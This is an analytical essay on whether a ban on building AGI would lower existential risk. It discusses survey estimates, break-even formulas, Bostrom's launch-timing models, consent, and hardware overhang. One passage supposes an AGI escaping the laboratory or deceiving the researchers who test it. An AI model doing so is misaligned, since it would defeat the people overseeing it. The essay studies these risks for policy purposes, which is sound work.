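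It is hard to know how well the sample represents the field. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods, but even a well-run survey cannot measure the views of people who did not reply.

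Risk estimates can differ severalfold depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked people at a Harvard event on AI risk a similar question, and their average answer before the event began was 50.5%. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at one university put the risk between 60% and 80%, while some respondents thought it was low and others said nobody knew enough to give a number.

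Estimates from people who have worked at AI companies are mostly higher than the survey median, but they rest on different assumptions. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said about 50% with no stated deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's estimate is the most relevant to a ban because it assumes no intervention, but it is one person's opinion, reported secondhand.

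Irving's estimate came from interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented. Safety team members may know more about the danger than other researchers do, and they may also have chosen safety work because they were already worried, but their answers alone cannot show which matters more.

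A forecasting tournament gave a lower estimate, about a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have "catastrophic" outcomes by 2030. However, a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so the result is weak evidence about human survival.

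These inputs give an annual risk anywhere from about 0.03%, if AGI has a 0.9% chance of arriving each year and a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe once it arrives, to 25%, if both chances are 50%. The middle of the range is more plausible than either end, but no survey can show that 2% a year is correct.

### How large the background risk is

The natural part of the background risk is tiny. The evidence for this is unusually good, because humanity has survived for a very long time and scientists can compare its record with those of other mammals. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate of less than 1 in 870,000 a year for all natural dangers combined.

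People have created larger dangers than the natural ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* takes its figures from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, the same for climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. Together with natural risk, these total well under 0.005% a year. The numbers are low partly because even a war that killed billions might leave survivors who could rebuild.

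The calculations below use a background risk of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century. That is more than twenty times the sum of the dangers just listed, so it makes sense only for someone who expects most of the risk to come from future technologies. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* takes this view, citing synthetic biology, nanotechnology and autonomous weapons, and raises the possibility that some of them could eventually let almost anyone cause an existential catastrophe. Unlike natural risk, the risk from these technologies can't be estimated from a long record.

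### When a ban lowers the risk

Let *p0* be the chance of catastrophe if someone builds AGI now, and *p1* the chance if people build it after a ban that has held. Let *pB* be the chance if someone builds it in breach of the ban, and *q* the chance that this happens before the ban ends. Without a ban, the risk is *p0*. With one, it is

(1 − *q*) × *p1* + *q* × *pB*

The ban lowers the risk from AI if this total is less than *p0*, which means that

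*q* < (*p0* − *p1*) / (*pB* − *p1*)

The numerator is how much a ban reduces the risk if it holds, and the denominator is how much higher the risk is if the ban is breached than if it holds. The formula applies when *pB* is greater than *p0*, perhaps because a secret project would be rushed and have nobody to check its work. If building AGI in breach of a ban is no more dangerous than building it now, a ban that makes later AGI safer reduces the risk from AI no matter how likely a breach is.

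Suppose that *p0* is 20%, *p1* is 5% and *pB* is 40%. These values are illustrative and don't come from a survey. The ban then helps if the chance of a breach is below 43%, which for a 30-year ban means just under 1.9% a year. The actual chance of a breach depends mostly on what inspectors could detect and how governments would respond.

If AGI would have removed a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting 30 years adds about 3 percentage points to the risk under the ban. This lowers the limit on *q* to about 34%, or 1.4% a year. The limit should be slightly higher, because AGI would remove the background risk only if it went well.

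The table varies the inputs. The last column includes the background risk.

| Risk if built now | Risk after a ban that holds | Risk if built in breach | Highest chance of breach at which a ban helps | The same, with background risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 40% | 43% | 34% |
| 20% | 10% | 40% | 33% | 23% |
| 20% | 15% | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| 20% | 5% | 25% | 75% | 60% |
| 20% | 5% | 60% | 27% | 22% |
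| 50% | 10% | 70% | 67% | 62% |
| 4% | 1% | 8% | 43% | Less than 1% |

The AI risks in the bottom row are all one-fifth of those in the top row, but without background risk the limit is the same 43%. Someone who thinks AI is only moderately dangerous could therefore support a ban on the same terms as someone much more frightened. Including background risk almost eliminates the less worried person's case for a ban, because three percentage points of added risk cancel nearly everything the ban could gain. To support a 30-year ban, that person needs to believe that the background risk is well below 0.1% a year, or that AGI would not remove it.

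The table also shows that the ban's benefit depends heavily on what researchers achieve during it. If the risk is still 15% after 30 years, the ban helps only when a breach is quite unlikely.

Yearly figures alone make a ban look better than it is. With a 1.4% chance of breach each year and a 40% chance that a breach ends in catastrophe, the annual risk during the ban is about 0.7%, including background risk. That is about a third of the 2% a year in the example without a ban. Yet 1.4% is the breach rate at which this ban stops helping, because the lower risk lasts for 30 years and people still face a 5% transition risk at the end if the ban has held.

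### How long it pays to wait

A ban of 30 years is an arbitrary choice. A simple model gives the best waiting time if three things hold: people can choose when to build AGI, safe AGI would end the background risk, and only the survival of humanity counts. (Bostrom has a different model, which counts individual lifespans.)

Let *r* be the current transition risk and suppose research cuts it at a rate *g* each year. Let *b* be the background risk. Waiting another year lowers the transition risk by *g* × *r*. But there is also a chance *b* of dying from something else first, which matters only in the cases where AGI would have gone well, a share of 1 − *r*. Waiting therefore pays as long as *g* × *r* is greater than *b* × (1 − *r*), or

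*r* > *b* / (*g* + *b*)

If research cuts the transition risk by 5% of its current level each year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, people should wait until the transition risk falls to about 2%. Starting from 20%, that takes about 46 years. The total risk, including background risk, would be about 6.4%, compared with 20% for building immediately.

The answer is very sensitive to both rates. With a background risk of 1% a year, people in the model should build once the transition risk falls to about 17%, which takes less than four years. If research cuts the transition risk by only 1% of its level each year, they should wait until it falls to about 9%, which would take almost 80 years. If research doesn't reduce the transition risk at all, waiting only adds background risk, so they should build immediately however dangerous AGI is.

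*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes a different pattern of progress. It guesses that AGI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On those numbers, delay keeps reducing total risk until the problem is nearly solved, because any plausible background risk is far below one point a year. But the paper also mentions a reason to expect less progress during a ban. Researchers do more relevant work when they know which techniques the first AGI will use, and under a long ban they might not know.

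The model also assumes that nobody breaches the ban. Adding a 1% chance of a breach each year, with the same 40% risk if one happens, raises the transition risk that people should accept from 2% to about 8%. The best waiting time falls from 46 years to about 18. A weakly enforced ban, even one that starts well, should therefore be shorter than a well-enforced one, unless enforcement improves over time.

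Governments may not want to wait as long as humanity should. A government that fears a 1% chance each year of its own destruction, perhaps in a war, could treat that as its background risk and build AGI once the transition risk fell to about 17%. If safety researchers lowered the transition risk from 25% to 15% and published their methods, such a government might decide to build, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 2%.

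### AGI as the way out of background risk

Some opponents of a ban argue that building AGI is the safest course because humanity is already in danger. As long as any background risk remains, catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. At 0.1% a year, humanity has even odds of lasting about 700 years. Aligned superintelligence could perhaps stop wars, detect new diseases and help people settle other planets. On this view, anyone who wants to ban AGI should propose another way to escape the background risk.

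The objection is strong against a permanent ban, but it needs much stronger assumptions to justify building AGI now. If the transition risk is 20% and research cuts it by 5% of its level each year, building immediately is safer than waiting only if the background risk exceeds 1.25% a year. At that rate, humanity would have less than a one-in-three chance of surviving another century without AGI. Few people who worry about pandemics and nuclear war are that pessimistic. The objection becomes much more plausible if alignment research is nearly stuck. If research cuts the risk by only 0.5% of its level each year, a background risk of about 0.13% a year is enough.

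The case for hurrying also depends on AGI removing background risk that weaker tools could not. Better vaccines, pathogen detection and arms control would reduce the benefit of hurrying. A ban that allowed narrow AI for these purposes would lose less than one that forbade most AI research. Even an AGI that its makers controlled perfectly might be used to start wars rather than prevent them.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the most careful case for a related claim, that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. In their simplest model, the annual risk depends only on how advanced technology is, and humanity has to pass through some dangerous levels before reaching safe ones. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level. If a dangerous level carries a risk of 0.2% a year, spending 100 years there gives about an 18% chance of catastrophe, and spending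 50 years gives about 9.5%. If humanity stayed there forever, catastrophe would eventually be certain.

They also give an economic reason to expect risk to fall later. As people become richer, they gain less from extra consumption and value their lives more, so they are willing to give up more for safety. With sensible policy, the annual risk can rise at first and then fall as technology advances. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists describe for pollution.

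Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns speeding up every technology together, so it is not a case against banning AGI. They acknowledge that holding back particular technologies while encouraging others may be better still, and they show that speeding up some technologies but not others can be disastrous. In one example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Critics of the AI race think AI capabilities are outpacing alignment research in the same way.

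Their result is also weaker when the danger comes from creating a technology. If a dangerous experiment carries the same risk whenever people do it, hurrying only brings the date forward, while never doing it avoids the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore find the effect of acceleration on transition risk ambiguous. If preparation makes the experiment safer, as supporters of a ban expect with AGI, that is a direct reason to delay it. Their work does show that a ban which slowed growth and medicine along with AGI would have drawbacks for safety as well as for comfort.

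### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody has a track record of predicting whether AGI will destroy humanity, so nobody can check whether an estimate of 10% is more accurate than one of 1% or 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about predictions of when AGI will arrive, and adds that researchers optimistic about AI's potential may be over-represented in surveys. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but he also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their*.

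Forecasts of nearer events are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey, opened in April 2026, that asked for the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answers from experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) were all between 3 and 4 hours, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Accurate answers to questions like this would be a reason to take someone's dates for AGI more seriously. They would be much weaker evidence for that person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which depends on how an AGI behaves rather than when it arrives.

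The break-even condition also needs numbers that the surveys above did not cover. Their questions were about future AI in general, not AGI built after 30 years of alignment research or by a secret project in breach of a treaty. How much risk of cheating a ban can tolerate depends largely on the difference in risk between those two cases, and for now any estimate of that difference is a guess. Researchers could at least find out whether experts make similar guesses by asking the same people for all three probabilities, defining AGI in the question and specifying a date for each probability.

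## Would the lives lost by waiting outweigh the risk avoided?

The waiting times in the last section took into account only whether humanity survives, not deaths from ordinary causes during a ban. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year, so almost 1.9 billion would die during a 30-year ban if that rate held. If superintelligence could cure ageing and disease, many of them might have lived much longer without the ban.

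Bostrom (2026) develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it. The patient may be wise to wait for a better surgeon, but waiting is also dangerous. Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" view, which here means that he considers only the interests of people now alive, and he leaves future generations for later work.

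### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes the average person has 40 years left to live, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

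If a failed launch kills everyone at once, and the chance of failure is *x*, launching raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but that limit depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says it is potentially "highly misleading" to read him as concluding that a 97% risk is acceptable. The calculation shows only that average lifespan would rise. It leaves out how the gains are distributed and the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower, and it counts a 1,400-year life as exactly 35 times as valuable as a 40-year one.

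### When waiting makes the launch safer

Bostrom's next model allows for delay. Let *m0* be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m1* the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe at the moment of launch, which safety research cuts by a fraction *g* each year. If people launch after *t* years, their life expectancy is

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m0* *t*)) / *m0* + e^(−*m0* *t*) × (1 − *p*) / *m1*

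The first term is the years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Differentiating this shows that waiting pays only while

*p* > (*m0* − *m1*) / (*g* + *m0*)

With safety progress of 5% a year, the threshold is a risk of about 32%, where the gains and losses from waiting another year cancel out. (Bostrom's appendix converts the annual rate, *g*, to a continuous rate, −ln(1 − *g*), which gives 31.8%.) At that risk, another year of research adds about 23 expected years of life per person by making the launch safer. People also live through the year itself, which brings the gain to about 24 years. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, which reduces their expected life by about 24 years.

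On these numbers, people should launch immediately if the risk is 20%. If it is 50%, they should wait almost nine years to launch, until the risk has fallen to 32%.

The rule is almost the same as the waiting-time formula in the last section, but it uses people's ordinary death rate instead of the background risk to humanity. In that formula, a background risk of 0.1% a year meant waiting until the transition risk fell to about 2%. The death rate Bostrom uses is 25 times higher, so the transition risk at which he would stop waiting is far higher too.

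Assuming a constant death rate is questionable. A rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths too early. It implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, but the real number is less than a third of that because most people alive today are decades from dying. With the real rate of roughly 0.8%, waiting another year is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 12%. That threshold would rise as today's population aged, but someone who puts the risk at 20% should still wait at least a few years instead of launching immediately.

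### Discounting, risk aversion and quality of life

Bostrom then adds three complications, one at a time. He discounts future years by 3% a year, since people may care less about the distant future. He assumes life after a successful launch would be twice as good. Finally, he allows for risk aversion, so each extra year is worth less to someone who already expects a long life. The table gives the best waiting time for some of his cases.

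| Risk if launched now | Yearly cut in risk | Basic model | With discounting | With better lives too | With risk aversion too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
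| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

A commenter on the LessWrong version rebuilt the basic model and found one error in Bostrom's table. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 31 years, not the 14 listed.

Most of the waits are short, but the wait is long when the risk is high and falls slowly. Very fast progress in reducing the risk shortens the wait because researchers soon finish most of the work. Very slow progress can also shorten it, because waiting then achieves little.

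Discounting lengthens the wait in the basic model because it reduces the value of the centuries people hope to gain. If life after the launch would be much better, discounting can shorten the wait, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

Risk aversion matters less than one might expect, partly because Bostrom assumes only a moderate amount of it. His middle value, taken from health economics, makes a 1,400-year life worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year one. Someone with this attitude would refuse a coin flip between dying now and doubling their remaining years, but would accept it if winning multiplied those years by 2.6. Many people would surely refuse that too, and for them Bostrom's waiting times are too short. Even with risk aversion, if safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, people who start from a risk of 50% or more should launch once it falls to about 21%.

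### Why Bostrom wants a late pause

Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after someone has built AGI but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the real system, and use its abilities to help them, instead of guessing what it will be like. In his example, they cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for just under four months and 25% a year for the next twelve. By then the risk has roughly halved. Progress then slows to 5% or 10% a year, and after another five years to 2%.

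Suppose that AGI is five years away, and that safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year both before AGI arrives and after the burst. If the risk today is 20%, people should pause for about nine months once AGI exists. If it is 50%, they should pause for 1.3 years, and if it is 95%, for five years. If they could also speed up AGI, they should build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, whether the risk today is 20% or 50%. Bostrom summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

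Safety tests could improve the decision about when to launch. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it repeatedly. In the five-year example, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%, because people wait longer when a system keeps failing them.

If Bostrom is right about the burst, a ban on building AGI imposes the delay when safety research is least productive. But he chose the rates to illustrate the idea and did not measure them. He also assumes that AGI cannot cause a catastrophe until people launch it. Someone who thinks it might escape from the laboratory, or deceive the researchers testing it, has a strong reason to stop earlier. A late pause also requires a developer to hold back its product when it is most valuable. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading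 company is now only a few months ahead, which leaves it little time to pause alone.

### Whether the medical gains need superintelligence

The benefits people would forgo under a ban depend on what medicine could achieve without superintelligence. Bostrom's basic model assumes that death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds. But he notes elsewhere that treatments from near-AGI systems would need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. Even with superintelligence, testing and distributing treatments might take years, and people would keep dying in the meantime.

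One commenter complains that Bostrom treats other routes to a longer life as a side case and never estimates their probability. He does model a fall in death rates before the launch. He says that if people became confident that ageing would soon slow by 90%, it could make sense to wait 50 years, since most people now alive would live to benefit. In his basic formula, with safety progress of 5% a year, cutting the assumed death rate by 90% lowers the launch threshold from 32% to about 3%. He replied to commenters that better longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal wait, but that progress so far has been slow.

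Another commenter calls the choice between superintelligence and no progress a false dichotomy, because narrower AI could also bring large benefits. This is a good reason not to count every cure that superintelligence might bring as a loss caused by a ban. If a ban still allowed AI for biology, as Aguirre's plan for Tool AI would, fewer lives would be lost by waiting, and any success in slowing ageing would make a long ban easier to justify. The objection is weaker if only a system with broad, superhuman abilities could stop ageing in time for people alive today.

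### Whether future generations count

On a person-affecting view, human extinction is as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, but on many other views it is far worse because it also prevents every later generation from existing. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds it striking that Bostrom focuses on existing people, because Bostrom's earlier work on the far future helped to found longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. He thinks this focus lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that readers will still take as advice.

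The LessWrong user habryka goes further and calls this moral view "deeply sociopathic". He argues that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably died out. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the view all things considered, but that it could be one element of a more plausible position. He adds that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

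That seems true, but it does not justify giving future people no weight, and even a small weight changes the results greatly. One commenter asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. On Bostrom's formula, the extra delay cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. If people were willing to give up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's basic table.

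How much people care about the distant future is unclear. Another commenter cites two pieces of evidence to suggest they care little: falling birth rates, and a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Birth rates are weak evidence, since someone can want humanity to continue without wanting more children.

Another objection draws on a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk of catastrophe to mean the expected share of people who die. His simplest model then treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain version monstrous. But it would leave survivors who could rebuild, so anyone who cares about future generations has a reason to think the gamble is even worse. Bostrom replied that killing people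 at random may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, and that the certain version creates extreme inequality. The first point could excuse a government that merely failed to ban AI, but it does much less to excuse a company that knowingly launched a dangerous system.

### Consent and who bears the risk

Most people have never agreed to take the risk of building AGI. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Nobody has tested that guess, but he is right that raising average life expectancy is not the same as giving people what they want.

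Jan Kulveit objects in the LessWrong discussion that a count of healthy years leaves out other things people may want, such as for the world not to end or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that a patient can benefit from an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that the calculation cannot settle who should decide. A ban raises a problem of consent too, since a dying person who wants to gamble on AGI would permanently lose the chance. Still, if a public vote were one condition for lifting the ban, people would at least have a say before an irreversible launch.

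People's interests also differ by age and health. Under Bostrom's formula, with safety progress of 5% a year, someone with 10 years left to live should accept a launch at a risk of 66%, and someone with 70 years left should accept one at 21%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, because poor, old and sick people have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects one argument for a later launch, that a person who reaches 70 has already had a full life, because old age might no longer bring illness and decline.

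This argument depends on the worst off receiving the treatment. One commenter suggests that only billionaires might get the long lives. If 10% of people got 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, the limit in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 77%. With 1%, it would fall to 25%, and nearly everyone would face the danger without the benefit. Another commenter fears that people who controlled an obedient superintelligence could force everyone else into inescapable servitude. Bostrom's models include no outcome worse than death, so anyone who takes that fear seriously should set a lower limit than the models give.

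### What economists add

The economist Charles Jones studies a similar trade-off, but starts with the benefits of greater wealth. According to Bostrom, Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income stops improving people's lives.

Suppose people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it, and AI would make them 50 times richer. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, they should accept a one-off risk of death of up to about 40%. If the benefit of extra income fades faster, so that no amount of wealth could make a year more than one-sixth better, the limit is 14%. Longer lives raise the limit much more than greater wealth does. If AI also doubled the years people had left, the limit would rise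 from 14% to 57%. Jones likewise finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI reduces mortality.

Jones's earlier work suggests that rich societies should be more cautious. *Life and Growth* (2016) argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and extra years of life matter more, so it can make sense to restrain growth or redirect research towards saving lives.

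By the same reasoning, even people who care only about those now alive should spend heavily on faster safety research, whether or not they want a ban. With the example's values, someone with 40 years left should give up 1% of a year's consumption to cut their risk of death by only 0.004 percentage points.

### Why some favour a long ban and others a short pause

The main disagreement is about how much worse extinction is than the deaths of everyone now alive. Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about a ban for this reason. Suppose they both accept the figures in the last section's waiting-time example, where the risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by 5% of its level each year. The one who cares only about humanity's survival should wait about 46 years, as before. The one who cares only about the lifespans of existing people should launch immediately if people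 die at the rate Bostrom assumes, or after a few years if they die at the actual rate.

Someone who is pessimistic enough can favour a long ban without caring about future generations. If the risk is 80% and falls by only 1% a year, people who want the longest possible lives should wait 14 years, or 76 if they discount the future by 3% a year. If launching is almost certain to kill everyone and research achieves nothing, they should never launch. Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk close to that level, but they hope that enhanced researchers could eventually reduce it.

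Someone who cares a great deal about future generations can also prefer a late, short pause if they think most useful safety research is impossible until AGI exists. They would need to believe that researchers could study AGI without losing control of it, and that its owners would be willing to wait.

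## Could a ban make catastrophe more likely?

Someone who would gladly wait decades for safer AI could still oppose a ban if it seemed likely to backfire. A ban might make the eventual arrival of superintelligence more sudden, leave the work to more reckless people, or grant governments powers they would not give up. In the break-even condition, such failures either make a breach more dangerous or reduce the benefit of a ban that holds.

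### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power that builds up during a halt and could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the halt ends. The computing power of leading AI clusters has grown about 2.5 times a year, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 98. A training run that took three months when a ban began would then take about a day. A new three-month run could use about 98 times as much computing power as before, and nobody would have experience with systems trained on amounts in between.

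Research would probably speed up by less than that. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race between a leading country and a follower, and assumes research speed rises with the square root of computing power. On that assumption, 98 times the computing power makes research about ten times as fast, not counting any help from better AI.

Plan A, a treaty proposed by the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China slow the race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. The project prefers this to a complete and permanent pause, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Companies and countries would keep accumulating chips in the meantime, so an intelligence explosion would be faster if the deal collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that it would run 25 times faster after a collapse in 2033 and about 600 times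 faster after one in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. More projects would also have enough chips to start one.

Plan A proposes making the build-up reversible. Each side would hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or both would build them in third countries, where destroying them would be less likely to start a world war. This might work, but a government planning to break the treaty would have a strong reason to disable the switches first.

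An overhang is also dangerous while a ban is still in force. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If computing power doubles every six months, the follower would need only 5.7 months after a two-year pause, so the leader would have less than half as long to notice and respond. These figures are hypothetical, but the direction of the effect seems hard to dispute.

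The historical evidence is somewhat reassuring. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for similar jumps in other technologies and summarises the result as "No". In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one participant identifies land speed records as a partial example, though the jump did not last. The American navy between the world wars looked somewhat similar, but the navies of the other great powers did not. This evidence is fairly weak, because governments have rarely halted a technology while its main input kept growing this fast.

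A ban that also limited chips would avoid much of the overhang. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests capping how much AI computing power manufacturers may produce each year, though it notes that this would raise prices for consumers. Suppose the world's stock of chips has been growing by a factor of 2.5 each year. About 60% of the stock would be less than a year old. If production were held at its current level, the stock would be four times as large after five years, instead of 98 times. Removing the overhang completely would mean stopping production and dismantling existing chips. The MIRI draft does neither, because Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using today's AI. They acknowledge that this could leave a short breakout time (the time a violator would need to build the forbidden system). If governments dismantled the chips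 and the supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

Even a strict limit on chips would leave an overhang of better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Over five years it would fall by a factor of 243, which, combined with 98 times the hardware, is equivalent to almost 24,000 times as much computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many known innovations could have been developed under various caps on computing power, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research. Plan A would instead make companies publish new algorithms and let a consortium forbid the dangerous ones. Forethought objects that a defector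 could then adopt all the forbidden methods almost immediately.

An orderly end to a ban would be much safer than a collapse. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how a developer could use the computing power gained during a ban to be more careful. If computing power quadruples during a year's halt, the developer can then match its original pace of progress with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use some of the rest for safety. Competitors would be tempted to go faster, so governments would need to enforce the slower pace. The overhang is therefore mainly an objection to bans that might collapse, or that expire on a fixed date with nothing to replace them.

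### Less careful builders

In 2012, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt argued that a failed ban could be far riskier than no ban. They expected countries to violate it systematically, as had happened with restrictions on nuclear weapons. AGI development would move from cooperative developed countries to "rogue nations". This might slow the work somewhat, but the first AGI would be less likely to come from people who cared about making it ethical.

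Bostrom thinks a pause could drive AI development underground or to less cooperative states, and that countries which signed an agreement might run secret programmes. He also warns that exemptions for national security would move AI from civilian companies into the armed forces. That might lead to more destructive uses, less public oversight and less competent work on alignment, and it could make it easier for a small group to stage a coup with AI's help.

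The risk that a ban could move development from leading companies to secret projects matters more if those companies are relatively safe. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, as MIRI's researchers believe, a careful company is not much safer than a reckless one. Someone who expects the leading companies to keep a superintelligence under control, and a secret military project to fail, has much more reason to worry about this shift.

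Less careful builders would probably also be slower, because they learn from the leaders. In Gan's example, ideas spreading from the leader account for 81% of the follower's initial progress. That contribution shrinks as the follower catches up with a leader that has stopped. The 81% comes from the model, and nobody has measured the real share, but a project that could no longer read the leaders' papers or hire their staff would surely find the work harder. This is less reassuring if a superpower runs a secret programme, which could employ experienced researchers, or if thieves steal a nearly finished system. The objection is strongest when a ban exempts armies or leaves out a capable country.

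### A ban by one country

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a halt within the United States might be the easiest first step, since an international agreement would take longer. It does not settle how much time the halt would need to gain or how far ahead American companies are. If China caught up before the two countries reached an agreement, the United States would have to either fall behind or resume a closer race with less time for caution.

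Gan finds that even national rules milder than a ban can raise global risk. One rule caps the monthly risk of catastrophe that a company may create. Another makes companies use older AI models for their research. In his example, both reduce the chance that the leading country causes a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one. They slow the leader most near the end of development, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Reserving fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly.

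Bostrom is more favourable to a leading developer using up its own lead to take extra precautions. This needs no enforcement agency, but leads are now so small that it could not last long. A national halt makes more sense as a way to gain time for an agreement that governments are already negotiating than as a lasting policy.

### Safety research that a ban would prevent

If safety research is most productive once AGI exists, as Bostrom argues, a ban denies researchers the systems they most need to study. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes a practical version of this objection in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a 2025 podcast debate about the Statement on Superintelligence. He argues that to find out whether superintelligence is safe, someone has to build at least large parts of it and test them in a restricted setting, rather than speculate.

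This is a serious problem for the Statement. If scientists cannot agree that superintelligence is safe until someone builds it, and nobody may build it until they agree, the ban can never end. An authorised project could resolve this, but only by doing some of the dangerous work that the ban is meant to prevent.

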